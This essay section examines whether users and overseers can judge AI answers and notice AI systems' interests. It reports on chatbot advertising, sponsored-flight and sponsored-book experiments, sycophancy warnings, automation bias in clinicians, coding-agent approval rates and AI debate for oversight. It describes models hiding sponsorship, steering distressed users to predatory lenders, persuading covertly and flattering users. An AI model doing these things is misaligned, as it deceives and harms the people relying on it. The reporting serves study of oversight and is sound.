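One objection is that none of this matters much if AI systems are usually right. People trust calculators and train timetables without testing them, and a person who overrides a good system will often make things worse. The evidence gives this objection a lot of support. When participants in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues rejected a model's answer to a multiple-choice question and chose another, they were right 33% of the time. The model had been right on 39% of those questions, even though it was weak and participants doubted its answers.

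*Presenting Large Language Models as Companions* (2025) reports that people using an AI were right on about 67% of questions when it was right and 25% when it was wrong. If those rates held for an AI that was right 90% of the time, people would be right on about 63% of questions, compared with 90% if they copied every answer. Copying would beat their own judgement for any AI that was right more than about 43% of the time. People would probably rely more on an AI they knew to be right 90% of the time, but they would have to become much better at choosing which answers to trust before they did better than copying.

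A better comparison is with a check that settles the matter, such as asking a pharmacist. Suppose again that taking the sleep supplement has a benefit of 3 if it is safe and a harm of 7 if it isn't, and that a chatbot known to be right 95% of the time calls it safe. Without a check, the user should take it, and the expected harm from a wrong answer is 0.05 × 7 = 0.35. A check would prevent that harm, so trusting the chatbot is reasonable if asking the pharmacist is more trouble than 0.35. If the harm from an unsafe supplement were 100 instead, the user shouldn't take it on the chatbot's word alone, and a check would be worth 0.95 × 3 = 2.85, because there is a 95% chance it would show that the supplement is safe.

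The calculation assumes that the chatbot's 95% accuracy applies to this question. Suppose nine in ten of a user's questions are easy and the chatbot gets 99% of them right, while the rest are about how supplements and medicines interact and it gets 59% of those right. Its overall accuracy is still 95%. But 59% is below the 70% needed to justify taking the supplement when the possible loss is 7, so a user who relies on the overall figure will take it by mistake.

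In *The Decision to Verify*, participants who trusted the chatbot more gave more accurate answers when it was right and less accurate ones when it was wrong. Participants who were more familiar with the topic also tended to be less accurate when the chatbot was wrong.

General warnings don't identify which answers users should doubt. *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026) found that information about the risks of using language models for health questions lowered people's trust in the models. But the information didn't significantly change people's already fairly high confidence in deciding when to rely on them.

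Ordinary experience may even make the problem worse. Users quickly find out whether a chatbot was right about a dripping tap or a shop's opening hours, and it usually is. They may never find out whether it was right about a liver condition. Their feedback therefore comes mostly from easy questions, and it can lead them to trust the system on hard ones. Similarly, the students who saw an adviser answer four questions correctly then gave up their own correct answer to a fifth on its advice.

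## Whether users notice and discount an AI system's interests

People who can't tell how often a chatbot is right about the liver can still ask who gains from its answer. If they find out that a sponsor influenced the answer, they can give it less weight.

### What companies gain from an answer

The newest of these interests is advertising. OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. At the end of August, OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ad revenue at $1 billion a year. By 21 October, ads were available in 89 countries and more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

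According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, people on the Free and Go plans may see a labelled ad below an answer. OpenAI chooses among eligible ads partly by relevance to the conversation and partly by advertisers' bids. It says the ads run on separate systems from the chat model and advertisers can't alter the answers. It also keeps ads out of conversations about personal health, so a question about the sleep supplement shouldn't produce one in ChatGPT, though a pharmacy chain with its own chatbot doesn't have to follow that rule.

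Sood (2026), in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*, reports that Google is extending labelled ads in AI Mode to ten more countries and, in the US, to follow-up questions. Google also plans to put sponsored recommendations in AI-generated answers, according to Business Today's *Google’s Search growth slips to 12%*. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* reports that Anthropic has promised to keep ads, unsolicited product placement and advertisers' influence on answers out of its chatbot Claude.

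In September OpenAI began testing business-sponsored chatbots through which people who click an ad can question the seller directly. OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI* calls them Sponsored Agents. CNA's *OpenAI tests advertiser-sponsored agents, expands AI tools for ChatGPT ads* reports that they are clearly labeled and kept separate from the user's original chat.

Users have to take OpenAI's word that ads don't affect ordinary answers. OpenAI reported in a March update to *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026) that ads had no impact on its measures of consumer trust. You would expect the same result whether ads left the answers unchanged or affected them without anyone noticing.

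Outsiders can't easily test whether ads affect a chatbot's recommendations, because the recommendations vary. In *If I Had to Buy Just ONE*, Uberti-Bona Marin, Bertaglia and colleagues (2026) put 117 real product questions to ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews three times each. The recommended products often changed between repetitions, so one odd recommendation doesn't show that ads influenced it. The audit didn't test for ad influence itself. It also found that ChatGPT expressed a preference in the first person, such as "my pick", in 79% of the answers that recommended a product, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews. Advice in this style sounds like a friend's, and people don't usually expect a friend to be paid for a recommendation.

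The deployer may have a separate interest, which it can serve through hidden instructions to the AI system. As of May 2026, *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* reported that no working system was known to openly auction places inside the text of an answer. Experiments with secretly sponsored chatbots therefore show what a deployer could do but aren't evidence that ChatGPT or Gemini does it.

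Even without advertisers, a developer has an interest in pleasing users, which can make a model sycophantic. This is probably the hardest interest for users to notice, because it slants answers towards what they already think.

### How models treat a paying sponsor

In flight-booking tests by Wu and colleagues, the models on average recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight to 64% of customers who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor.

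A model that favours sponsors less isn't necessarily more open about sponsorship. Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the more expensive sponsored flight far less often than Grok 4.1 Fast. But when customers had already chosen a flight and the model brought up a sponsored alternative, Claude left out the sponsorship about 98% of the time and Grok less than 40% of the time. A user who took openness as a sign of loyalty would have wrongly ranked Grok above Claude.

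The exact rates of concealment are uncertain because Wu and colleagues used another AI model to judge each answer. When *Just Ask for a Table* repeated the tests on other models, it used three AI judges on the same 1,000 replies. GPT-4o counted 33% of them as hiding the sponsorship, while an open-weight model counted 5%.

Even a deployer who tries to protect customers may fail. When Wu and colleagues instructed the models to act only in the customer's interest, many of them recommended the sponsored flight less often. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini mostly recommended it more often, in many cases more than 90% of the time. In another test, GPT-5.1 recommended a sponsored predatory lender to people in financial trouble 71% of the time. Newer models may behave better.

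### Choosing a book from a sponsored chatbot

Tests on models can't show whether people would notice or resist a sponsor's influence. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro tested this in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) with 2,012 frequent e-book readers, who each chose a Kindle book to receive after the experiment. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. Some participants used an ordinary search page and others a chatbot running on one of five models.

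| What participants used | Chose a sponsored book | Detection score |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot that showed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The persuading chatbot, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and to hide that it was doing so | 40.7% | 9.5% |

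People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Putting the sponsored books first made little difference, so most of the effect came from what the chatbot said about them. If that is true outside the experiment, users should worry much less about an ad below an answer than about a recommendation inside one. Hiding the aim made the chatbot less persuasive, but it was still far more persuasive than the search page.

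The detection score reflects both whether participants noticed a bias and how accurately they identified the sponsored products. After choosing, participants said whether they had perceived any bias or promotion. Those who said yes named the products they thought the system had favoured, and their score was the proportion of those products that were sponsored. Everyone who said no scored zero. With the persuading chatbot, 22.3% reported a bias, and on average 80.1% of the products they named were sponsored, so the average score was 17.9% (0.223 × 0.801). With the chatbot that hid its aim, 14.6% reported a bias. Few participants suspected anything, but those who did were usually right about which books were sponsored.

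The score probably understates how many people noticed. Participants who saw "Sponsored" labels scored only 35.1%, but most of them probably saw the labels, since they had been warned about them. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people may not have taken the sponsorship into account when judging whether the model was biased. Someone may think that a shop assistant who openly promotes certain books is just doing their job.

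The labels and warning lowered the rate at which people chose sponsored books by 5.7 percentage points, but the drop was not statistically significant. Based on the published standard errors, the true effect could plausibly be anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, so the labels may still have had some effect. But the persuading chatbot had raised the rate by 34 points over the neutral one, so even a fall of 12 would leave most of the chatbot's influence in place.

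Choosing a sponsored book was less clearly a mistake than following the recommendation for Wu's flights, which would have nearly doubled the fare. Sponsorship was random, so sponsored books were on average as good as the others, and they cost participants nothing extra. A reader who knew about the sponsorship could still sensibly pick a book if the chatbot's description made it sound appealing.

Salvi and colleagues also let participants swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, with no significant differences between groups. The researchers then revealed which books were sponsored and offered the swap again. The share who kept their book fell by 1.2 percentage points in the search group and by about 5 points in all three groups with a persuading chatbot, where roughly one in seven of those who had kept the book now gave it up. The drop in the chatbot groups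 was just as large among people who had seen the labels, so some of them apparently hadn't understood what the labels meant for their own choice.

### Showing people the chatbot's instructions

A more detailed disclosure had a much larger effect in an experiment on political persuasion. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) had 1,500 UK adults talk to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. They presented the conversation as outreach from a campaign promoting the policy, and instructed the chatbot to persuade people with facts and evidence without revealing that it was trying to persuade them. Participants rated their support for the policy from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation.

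Support rose by 12.6 points among people who got no disclosure. It rose by 13.1 points in a second group, who saw a card with an "AI-generated" label before the chat and a banner throughout it. It rose by only 6.3 points in a third group, whose card had the same label and also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for, its method and the order to conceal its goal.

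The AI label probably had no meaningful effect because it gave people no new information. In every group, including the one without a label, 98 or 99% of people knew they had been talking to an AI chatbot. People hadn't simply overlooked the label, since 97.8% of the second group remembered it. The evidence is also stronger than a non-significant difference alone. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr had decided in advance to treat any effect under 3.7 points as practically zero, and their data ruled out a larger one.

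The result shows that people discounted the chatbot's arguments, but not whether 6.3 points was the right amount of persuasion, because nobody worked out how far the arguments should have moved them. A campaigner can tell you something true and relevant, and you should then change your mind a little even if you know why they told you. Some participants may also have been reluctant to admit that a chatbot had persuaded them just after reading that it would try.

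The card disclosed the chatbot's goal and also its orders to hide that goal. A campaign that openly states its aim would have little reason to give such an order. If much of the effect came from learning about the concealment, an honest campaign's disclosure might reduce persuasion less than this one did. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the aim, the method and the concealment together, so they can't isolate the effect of each. They also picked issues on which an earlier chatbot had been unusually persuasive.

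People who saw the instructions found the campaign's methods less acceptable and supported stronger penalties against it. The AI label had neither effect. Campaigns therefore have good reason to use the label and withhold the instructions unless they are required to publish both.

### Warning people about flattery

When a chatbot is sycophantic, there may be no sponsor or campaign to disclose. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence*, Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues (2026) asked 2,610 people to talk to a chatbot about a real conflict with someone in their life. The chatbot was a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's behaviour as reasonable and justified. One group saw no banner, and a second saw one that read "This chatbot is AI, not human." A third group's banner warned that the chatbot "may agree with and validate you even when you are wrong."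 A fourth group saw the same warning with an added sentence about harm to relationships and well-being.

Once again, telling people that the chatbot was an AI had no detectable effect. The two warnings about sycophancy lowered people's trust in the chatbot, their view of its objectivity and how likely they were to use it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. Neither warning significantly changed how strongly people believed they were in the right or how willing they were to repair the relationship. Similarly, clients whose human advisers disclosed commissions have trusted the advice less but still felt pressure to take it.

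The paper's title is a little stronger than its evidence. The warnings reduced people's sense of being in the right by 0.08 and 0.09 standard deviations, which isn't far below the smaller effects on trust. Ibrahim and colleagues had set a rule that they would conclude a warning didn't meaningfully help only if the data ruled out an improvement of 0.15. For the sense of being in the right, the data allow improvements of up to 0.19 and 0.20, so the result is inconclusive by that rule. For willingness to repair the relationship, the data ruled out a 0.15 improvement from the longer warning but narrowly failed to rule it out for the shorter one. The experiment also had no neutral-chatbot group, so it can't show how much influence a warning could have removed.

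Still, neither warning had a large effect, and Ibrahim and colleagues suggest several reasons. Flattery may work by making people feel understood, and the warnings didn't change that feeling. People may also assume the warning applies to others, or think they now understand the system and so rely on it more. The first explanation fits the data best, but the experiment didn't test any of them directly.

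### Why the disclosures had different effects

| Disclosure | What people learned | Outcome | Effect on influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI label (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | They were talking to an AI | Support for a policy | Practically none |
| AI label plus instructions (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr) | What it would argue for, how, and that it would hide this | Support for a policy | Cut by about half |
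| "Sponsored" labels and a warning (Salvi and colleagues) | Which books it would promote | Choice of a book | 5.7 points lower, not significant |
| Sycophancy warnings (Ibrahim and colleagues) | It might agree with them even when they were wrong | Views and intentions about a personal conflict | Small at most, not significant |

A disclosure may work partly because it names the direction of the bias, but that can't be the whole explanation. People do need to know which side a source is on to discount its claims, and the AI label doesn't show this. But the "Sponsored" labels identified the exact books the chatbot was promoting, and the sycophancy warning said that the bias was towards the users themselves. In the political experiment, even people without a disclosure could have guessed the direction, because they knew the campaign was promoting the policy.

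The quoted instructions were also more specific and more certain than the other disclosures, because they described what this chatbot was about to do to the person using it. The sycophancy warning described what the chatbot "may" do, so people had to decide whether it was happening to them, which is hard to judge in the middle of a quarrel.

The difference is probably also partly due to what each experiment measured. A rating from 0 to 100 can register a small loss of confidence, but a choice between books changes only if another book becomes more attractive. If a label makes someone slightly less keen on a sponsored thriller they strongly preferred, they will still choose it, and the experiment will record no effect. The same amount of discounting could therefore be detected in the political experiment but not in the shopping one.

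People also need something to fall back on when they discount advice. Participants in the political experiment had already given an opinion on the policy. Book buyers who discounted the advice would have had to keep searching a large catalogue. In a personal quarrel, people fall back on their own version of events. If a chatbot would have agreed with them whatever they had done, its agreement is no evidence that they were right (a likelihood ratio of 1), so discounting it perfectly would return them to what they thought before the chat. That view may have been just as one-sided, and a warning banner would not give them the other person's side.

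The experiments used different topics, chatbots and tasks, so comparing them can't show which differences mattered. A better test would use one chatbot and one task, randomly vary whether people are told about the sponsor, the direction of the bias, the method of persuasion or the attempt at concealment, and measure both beliefs and choices. It should also make the sponsored option worse in only some cases, because people who discount well should reject it only when it is worse.

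### Persuasion knowledge

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr explain their result with the idea of persuasion knowledge, which Marian Friestad and Peter Wright proposed in 1994. People learn over time what persuaders want and which tactics they use. When people recognise that someone is trying to persuade them, they use this knowledge and become more critical. On this account, a disclosure helps only if it makes people recognise a persuasion attempt they would otherwise have missed.

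The political experiment fits this well. People who saw the instructions were more aware afterwards that someone had tried to persuade them than people who saw only the AI label, by 0.71 points on a seven-point scale. They also reported arguing back more in their heads and found the conversation more manipulative. The AI label alone didn't significantly increase awareness. But the awareness comparison was exploratory, and Rauchfleisch and Jungherr measured counterarguing after attitudes, so people may have reported more counterarguing because they hadn't been persuaded.

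The idea could also explain the low detection scores in the book experiment, since people can see a recommendation without recognising it as a sales pitch. Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024) found something similar in an earlier experiment, *GenAI Advertising*, in which 179 people used a chatbot that either worked normally or included relevant products in its answers, with or without a disclosure. People generally noticed the products but didn't necessarily think of them as ads. Without a disclosure, they rated the answers containing ads as more credible and helpful than the normal chatbot's.

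Persuasion knowledge is harder to apply to sycophancy. Most people know what a salesperson wants and how a sales pitch sounds. They may have no such understanding of a system that flatters them because its training rewarded approval, which can happen without anyone trying to persuade them. It would help to know whether people can learn to recognise this kind of agreement, and whether doing so makes them resist it. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr point out that any disclosure may lose its effect as people get used to it, which a single short conversation can't show.

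### Whether users look for the interest themselves

The experiments with books, policies and personal conflicts all showed people the disclosure. None of them let people look up who was paying for the chatbot or what its instructions were, so they can't show whether people would search for this information.

The closest evidence comes from a study by Tang and colleagues that included a clickable disclosure. Even with the disclosure on the screen, 49% of participants noticed no ads, and very few clicked on it. But several asked the chatbot about the ads, how it targeted them or how it made money. These questions were a real search for a conflict of interest, though the study was small and doesn't establish how common they are.

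Asking the chatbot can be a poor way to find out about its interests. The political chatbot had instructions not to reveal its goal, and the flattering one had instructions not to disclose its instructions. If a chatbot will deny having a sponsor whether or not it has one, its denial is not evidence. A denial can also be uninformed. According to OpenAI, ChatGPT can't see the ads that appear below its answers by default. To ask about an ad, a user has to open the ad's menu and choose "Ask ChatGPT", which shares the ad with the model. The same menu has an "About this ad" option that explains why the user is seeing the ad.

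To test properly whether users look for a chatbot's interests, researchers could put its sponsor's name and its instructions behind a button, then record who presses it and whether they do so before or after reading the answer. They could also show the same information to a random group who hadn't asked for it, to test whether people take it more seriously when they look it up themselves. If people press the button as rarely as they open the pages cited in Google's AI summaries, even an excellent disclosure would protect very few of them.

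### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 of the European Union's AI Act became applicable on 2 August 2026. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr describe it as requiring chatbot providers to make sure users know they are interacting with an AI system. The AI label in their experiment was a prominent version of this disclosure.

Such a notice seems to offer very little protection against persuasion. It made no meaningful difference to people's views on policy, and a similar banner had no detectable effect in the experiment on personal conflicts. Both experiments used text chatbots that people recognised as such, and the rule may help more where people could mistake a machine for a person, such as on the phone. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr also say that their results don't cover labels on AI-generated material in social media feeds, where people may not know who or what made it.

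One proposal is to borrow from the EU's Regulation 2024/900 on political advertising. It requires political ads to be identified as ads and to name their sponsors, and it requires that people targeted using their personal data be told the main reasons they are seeing the ad. The regulation doesn't govern chatbots, but a similar rule could require a chatbot's deployer to disclose whom the chatbot is working for and what it has been told to do. The evidence for such a rule is promising, though it comes mainly from one experiment with one model.

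A rule like this would depend on deployers telling the truth, so someone would have to check their claims. Some of the means to do this for ChatGPT may already exist. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated it a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, which brings independent audits and access to data for researchers, as Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues explain. Auditors could use these powers to test OpenAI's claim that ads don't influence answers. Other laws in the EU and the US also prohibit deceptive advertising, and Wu and colleagues think a chatbot that hides a sponsorship could break the US rules.

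### Asking the question differently

Users may not need disclosures if they can word their questions so that a sponsor's instructions have no effect. *Just Ask for a Table* tested four short additions to a customer's request for a flight. The table shows how often ten open-weight models then recommended the sponsored flight.

| What the customer added | Sponsored flight recommended |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% |
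| Act as my independent travel adviser | 20.1% |
| Disregard any instruction to favour sponsored airlines | 3.7% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% |
| First list every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% |

When the customer asked for a table, two OpenAI models never recommended the sponsored flight in 200 trials, compared with 53% of the time without that request. Telling one of them, GPT-4o, to put the customer first, as a well-meaning booking company might, lowered its rate only from 45% to 26%. In this test, the customer therefore had more control than the deployer.

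This is a strong result, and the technique is free to use. But the two most effective requests also told the model to choose by lowest price. That rule works for flights, where customers know what they want and can put it in a table column. Such a rule would be much harder to write for a book, or for a supplement whose effect on the liver the user can't assess. A table can also only include the options the deployer gives the model, and the deployer could leave out the cheapest flights. The instruction in these tests was mild, and a deployer could make it firmer.

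The extra sentences were tested only on flights. In a separate test, the same ten models promoted payday lenders to a person in financial distress in 958 of 1,000 trials, and the two OpenAI models did so in all 200 of their trials. *Just Ask for a Table* argues that better questions wouldn't help much in this case, because someone who urgently needs money can't compare offers.

The trials also involved no human users, so they show what happens when someone adds the right sentence but not how many people would think to add it. In the book experiment, some people talked to a chatbot that tried to persuade them without disclosing it, and fewer than a quarter of them reported any bias. So users who wait until they suspect a sponsor will mostly never ask for the table. To protect themselves this way, they would have to ask for it with every purchase, including the many where nobody is paying the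 chatbot's owner to steer them.

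## Whether overseers check better than users

Few users will ask for a neutral table before every purchase, but an organisation can pay someone to check the system's answers for them. For example, a pharmacist who reads a chatbot's answers before customers do has a duty to check them, and she knows more about medicines than most customers. Her employer can teach her how the system fails and show her test results, logs of past answers and the deployer's hidden instructions.

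The pharmacist's job is harder than the customer's in other ways. A customer asks one question and cares about the answer, while the pharmacist may have to read hundreds of answers in a shift, most of them fine and some about drugs she has never dispensed.

The better an overseer can judge a system's answers, the less she needs to know about the system. Suppose she doesn't know whether it is right 95% of the time or only 60%. On a subject she knows well, her verdict is correct 95% of the time, so she is 19 times as likely to approve a right answer as a wrong one. If her mistakes are independent of the system's, an answer she approves has a 99.7% chance of being right with the more accurate system and 97% with the less accurate one, so she hardly needs to find out which she has. On a subject where her verdict is no better than a coin flip, her approval leaves the chances at 95% and 60%, and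 she has to rely on the system's record and on who influenced it.

### Clinicians who receive faulty advice

Automation bias is the tendency to accept automated recommendations and ignore information that contradicts them. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, traces the idea to research on aviation. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice despite evidence against it, from errors of omission, where they fail to act because the system didn't prompt them. Most experiments measure errors of commission.

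*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. Forty-four doctors had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers deliberately put errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for those with error-free recommendations. The adjusted difference was 14 percentage points. Their first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the other group. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the participants in each group consulted ChatGPT.

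No group worked without AI, so the 14-point difference combines the harm from bad advice with the loss of the good advice that the other group had. The trial shows that doctors didn't catch enough of the errors, but it doesn't show that they would have done better without AI.

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 dermatology physicians first answered each question alone, which made it possible to measure how seeing an AI system's answer changed theirs. They then saw the AI's answer with its cited sources, rated whether each source supported it, and could revise their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. Physicians switched to the AI's answer 64% of the time when they had been wrong and the AI was right, and kept their own answer 65% of the time when they had been right and the AI was wrong.

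Citations made a large difference to both figures. Physicians adopted correct advice in 77% of cases when they thought at least one source supported the AI's answer, compared with 34% when they thought none did. But they resisted wrong advice in only 8 of 23 cases when a source seemed to support it, compared with 23 of 25 when none did. Chanda and colleagues rightly call this a safety risk, but the physicians' trust was reasonable. When a citation seemed to support the AI and only one of the AI and the physician was right, it was the AI 84% of the time. The published counts also imply that the AI alone was right on about 87.5% of the questions, so the physicians would have scored higher by copying it every time. However, a hospital needs overseers to catch errors that look well supported, which they can't do by copying the AI.

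The supporting citations may not have caused all of this, because physicians who already found an answer convincing may have been more willing to say that a source supported it.

None of these clinical studies measured whether overseers look for information about a source. Chanda and colleagues put the sources on the screen and told the physicians to rate them. There is therefore even less evidence on how overseers search than on how ordinary users do, because researchers have at least counted ordinary users' clicks.

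The harm also depends on how often the AI is wrong. In a randomised trial in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), pathologists saw a wrong AI prediction in only 120 of 5,264 observations, and in 32 observations (0.6%) their accuracy fell after they saw the AI's output. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), medical experts judged whether tumour cells made up more than a quarter of a tissue sample. In 38 of 560 assessments (about 7%) they abandoned a correct judgement after wrong AI advice, and in 29 they corrected a mistake after good advice, so on this measure the AI did slightly more harm than good. Time pressure made the errors that followed wrong advice larger, but it didn't make the experts give in to wrong advice more often.

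The 0.6% and 7% figures both include assessments in which the AI was right, so neither measures how carefully people checked.

### Whether expertise or training protects them

Experience helps, but less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to make the system seem credible, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

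| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well with good advice, so experience helped only when the advice was bad. Even then, the most experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* found a smaller effect in the same direction. Wrong AI feedback on X-rays lowered accuracy by 4.8 points across all participants and by 9.6 points among students.

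Medical expertise helped less in *Doctors vs. Algorithms* (Vinas, Blanco and Matute, 2026), where 105 doctors decided whether to give an invented drug to 60 fictitious patients. An AI had labelled half the patients as highly sensitive to the drug and half as barely sensitive. The labels were uninformative, since 70% of treated patients recovered in both groups, and the doctors learned the outcome after every decision. They still gave the drug to 89% of the "highly sensitive" patients and 56% of the others. At the end, they rated the drug's effectiveness at 69.5 out of 100 for the first group and 51 for the second, when the correct rating for both was 50.

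These doctors never saw the AI give a plainly wrong answer, unlike the students who learned from feedback to distrust a bad adviser. To judge the AI, they had to compare recovery rates across dozens of patients. They also treated fewer of the "barely sensitive" patients, so they saw fewer of them recover on the drug.

Distrust doesn't always change what professionals do either. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mostly of nurses, participants trusted incorrect recommendations less than correct ones but still accepted half of the incorrect ones. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting* cites research on chest X-rays in which clinicians followed wrong advice even after researchers told them the system was unreliable. Similarly, the warnings about flattery lowered people's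 trust in a chatbot without clearly reducing its influence.

All 44 doctors in the Pakistani trial had completed a 20-hour course on language models that covered how to evaluate the models' output critically. The course didn't make them immune to errors in that output. It may have helped, but the trial had no untrained group to compare them with.

More specific information seems to work better. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors with AI training worked through six cases. Three of ChatGPT's recommendations again contained serious errors. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a standard test and, for each recommendation, a traffic light based on ratings by three language models from different families. They scored 7.6 points higher than the doctors who saw the recommendations alone, though the true gain could plausibly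 be from 1 to 14 points.

The trial doesn't show which piece of information helped. The traffic light probably helped most, because it rated individual answers, and telling people an AI's overall accuracy had almost no effect in the age-guessing experiment by Kovach and colleagues. But the traffic light also makes the doctor rely on three more models. If they make the same mistake as ChatGPT, the doctor gets a green light on a wrong diagnosis.

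### Approving a coding agent's actions

Programmers who use a coding agent, an AI system that edits files and runs commands on their computer, are overseers too. By default, many agents have asked for permission before doing anything that might matter. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the plans it presents. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests.

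People delegate more to AI agents as they gain experience. According to a summary by jc-aiwiki of an earlier Anthropic report, people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent approve its own actions about 20% of the time, and those with 750 or more did so over 40% of the time. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, at a rate of about 9% compared with 5%. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes this as a move from approving each step to stepping in when something looks unusual.

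That reading is plausible, and the behavior it describes may even be a better way to oversee an agent. But people who reach 750 sessions are those who kept using the product, so they may have trusted it more from the start. The report, in a copy posted by The Greek Courier (2026), adds that the default settings require approval for every action, so some of the change may come from users adjusting the product to suit themselves.

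The 97% approval rate doesn't prove that people click without looking. If 97 out of 100 commands are harmless, a reviewer who rejects only the three harmful ones approves 97%, and so does someone who rejects three at random.

A high acceptance rate can be mostly justified, as it was in *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, where clinicians gave their own diagnosis before seeing the AI's. When the two differed, they accepted the AI's in 79% of cases, and 96% of those final diagnoses were right. When they rejected it, they were right only 32% of the time, so more scepticism would have made them less accurate. Professors rejected the AI's advice more often than junior doctors did, but they were still wrong in most of the cases where they rejected it.

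The contrast with plans is only suggestive. People may read plans more carefully than commands, but they may also reject a plan because they prefer a different design, a reason that doesn't apply to routine commands.

To find out whether approvers are paying attention, researchers have to include requests that should be refused and count how many the approvers catch. Anthropic tried this with paid testers and reports that they approved most of the dangerous commands. But Anthropic had an interest in the result, because it was comparing the testers with its own automated check, which it was about to make the default. The testers also had less to lose than people working on their own projects. The result may well be right, but someone with no stake in the automated check should repeat the test.

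### One AI adviser or two opposed ones

A programmer can at least read the command, but overseers increasingly have to judge outputs that they couldn't evaluate even with plenty of time. Researchers call the problem of supervising AI systems that produce such outputs scalable oversight. One way to study it is to give a person a question with two possible answers and no way to check them. In consultancy, a single AI adviser argues for an answer that the researchers assign, which is wrong half the time. In debate, two AI advisers argue for opposite answers.

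Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people questions about science-fiction stories that only the AI advisers had read. The advisers could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. People answered 60% of the questions correctly with no adviser, 78% with one and 88% with two who argued against each other. In related tests with AI judges, making a single adviser more persuasive lowered the judges' accuracy, but making both debaters more persuasive raised it.

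Later experiments dropped the hidden text and used subjects that people have opinions about or know little about. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) used claims about COVID-19, and *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) used little-known scientific and technological developments.

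| Experiment | Accuracy with one adviser | Accuracy with two opposed advisers |
|---|---|---|
| Khan and colleagues | 78% | 88% |
| Rahman and colleagues | 60.0% (61.4% beforehand) | 70.1% (63.2% beforehand) |
| Carro and colleagues | 48.8% (51.3% beforehand) | 57.6% (41.3% beforehand) |

Debate did better each time, but the newest result is weaker than it looks. The group that watched debates began below 50%, so its accuracy would have risen towards 50% even if the debates had led everyone to answer at random. The two final scores differ by 9 points, which is hard to distinguish from chance with 507 people split across five conditions. In another of those conditions, people read a debate and then answered a related question, and their accuracy of 58.4% wasn't significantly better than guessing.

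Rahman and colleagues' figures show that a single adviser misled people too often, even though it was more persuasive when it was right. It changed people's wrong answers about 75% of the time when it argued for the truth, and their right answers about half the time when it argued for a falsehood.

In all three experiments the adviser was wrong half the time, which is much worse than most AI systems people use, so simply deferring looks like a worse strategy than it would with a typical system. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested a more realistic case with 192 people, who questioned a language model about law, medicine and the grammar of an artificial language. The participants knew the model was usually right. After talking to it, they answered 71% of the questions correctly, significantly fewer than the 75% the model got right on its own.

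Half of the participants had first read the model's arguments for both answers. This didn't significantly improve their accuracy overall (73% compared with 69%), but it did make them more accurate on the questions the model got wrong. That gain may matter more than the overall difference, because an overseer's job is to catch such errors. In a second study, people who researched a system's answers online became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. Searching online similarly made people more likely to believe false news stories.

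### Opposition as a substitute for knowing an adviser's interests

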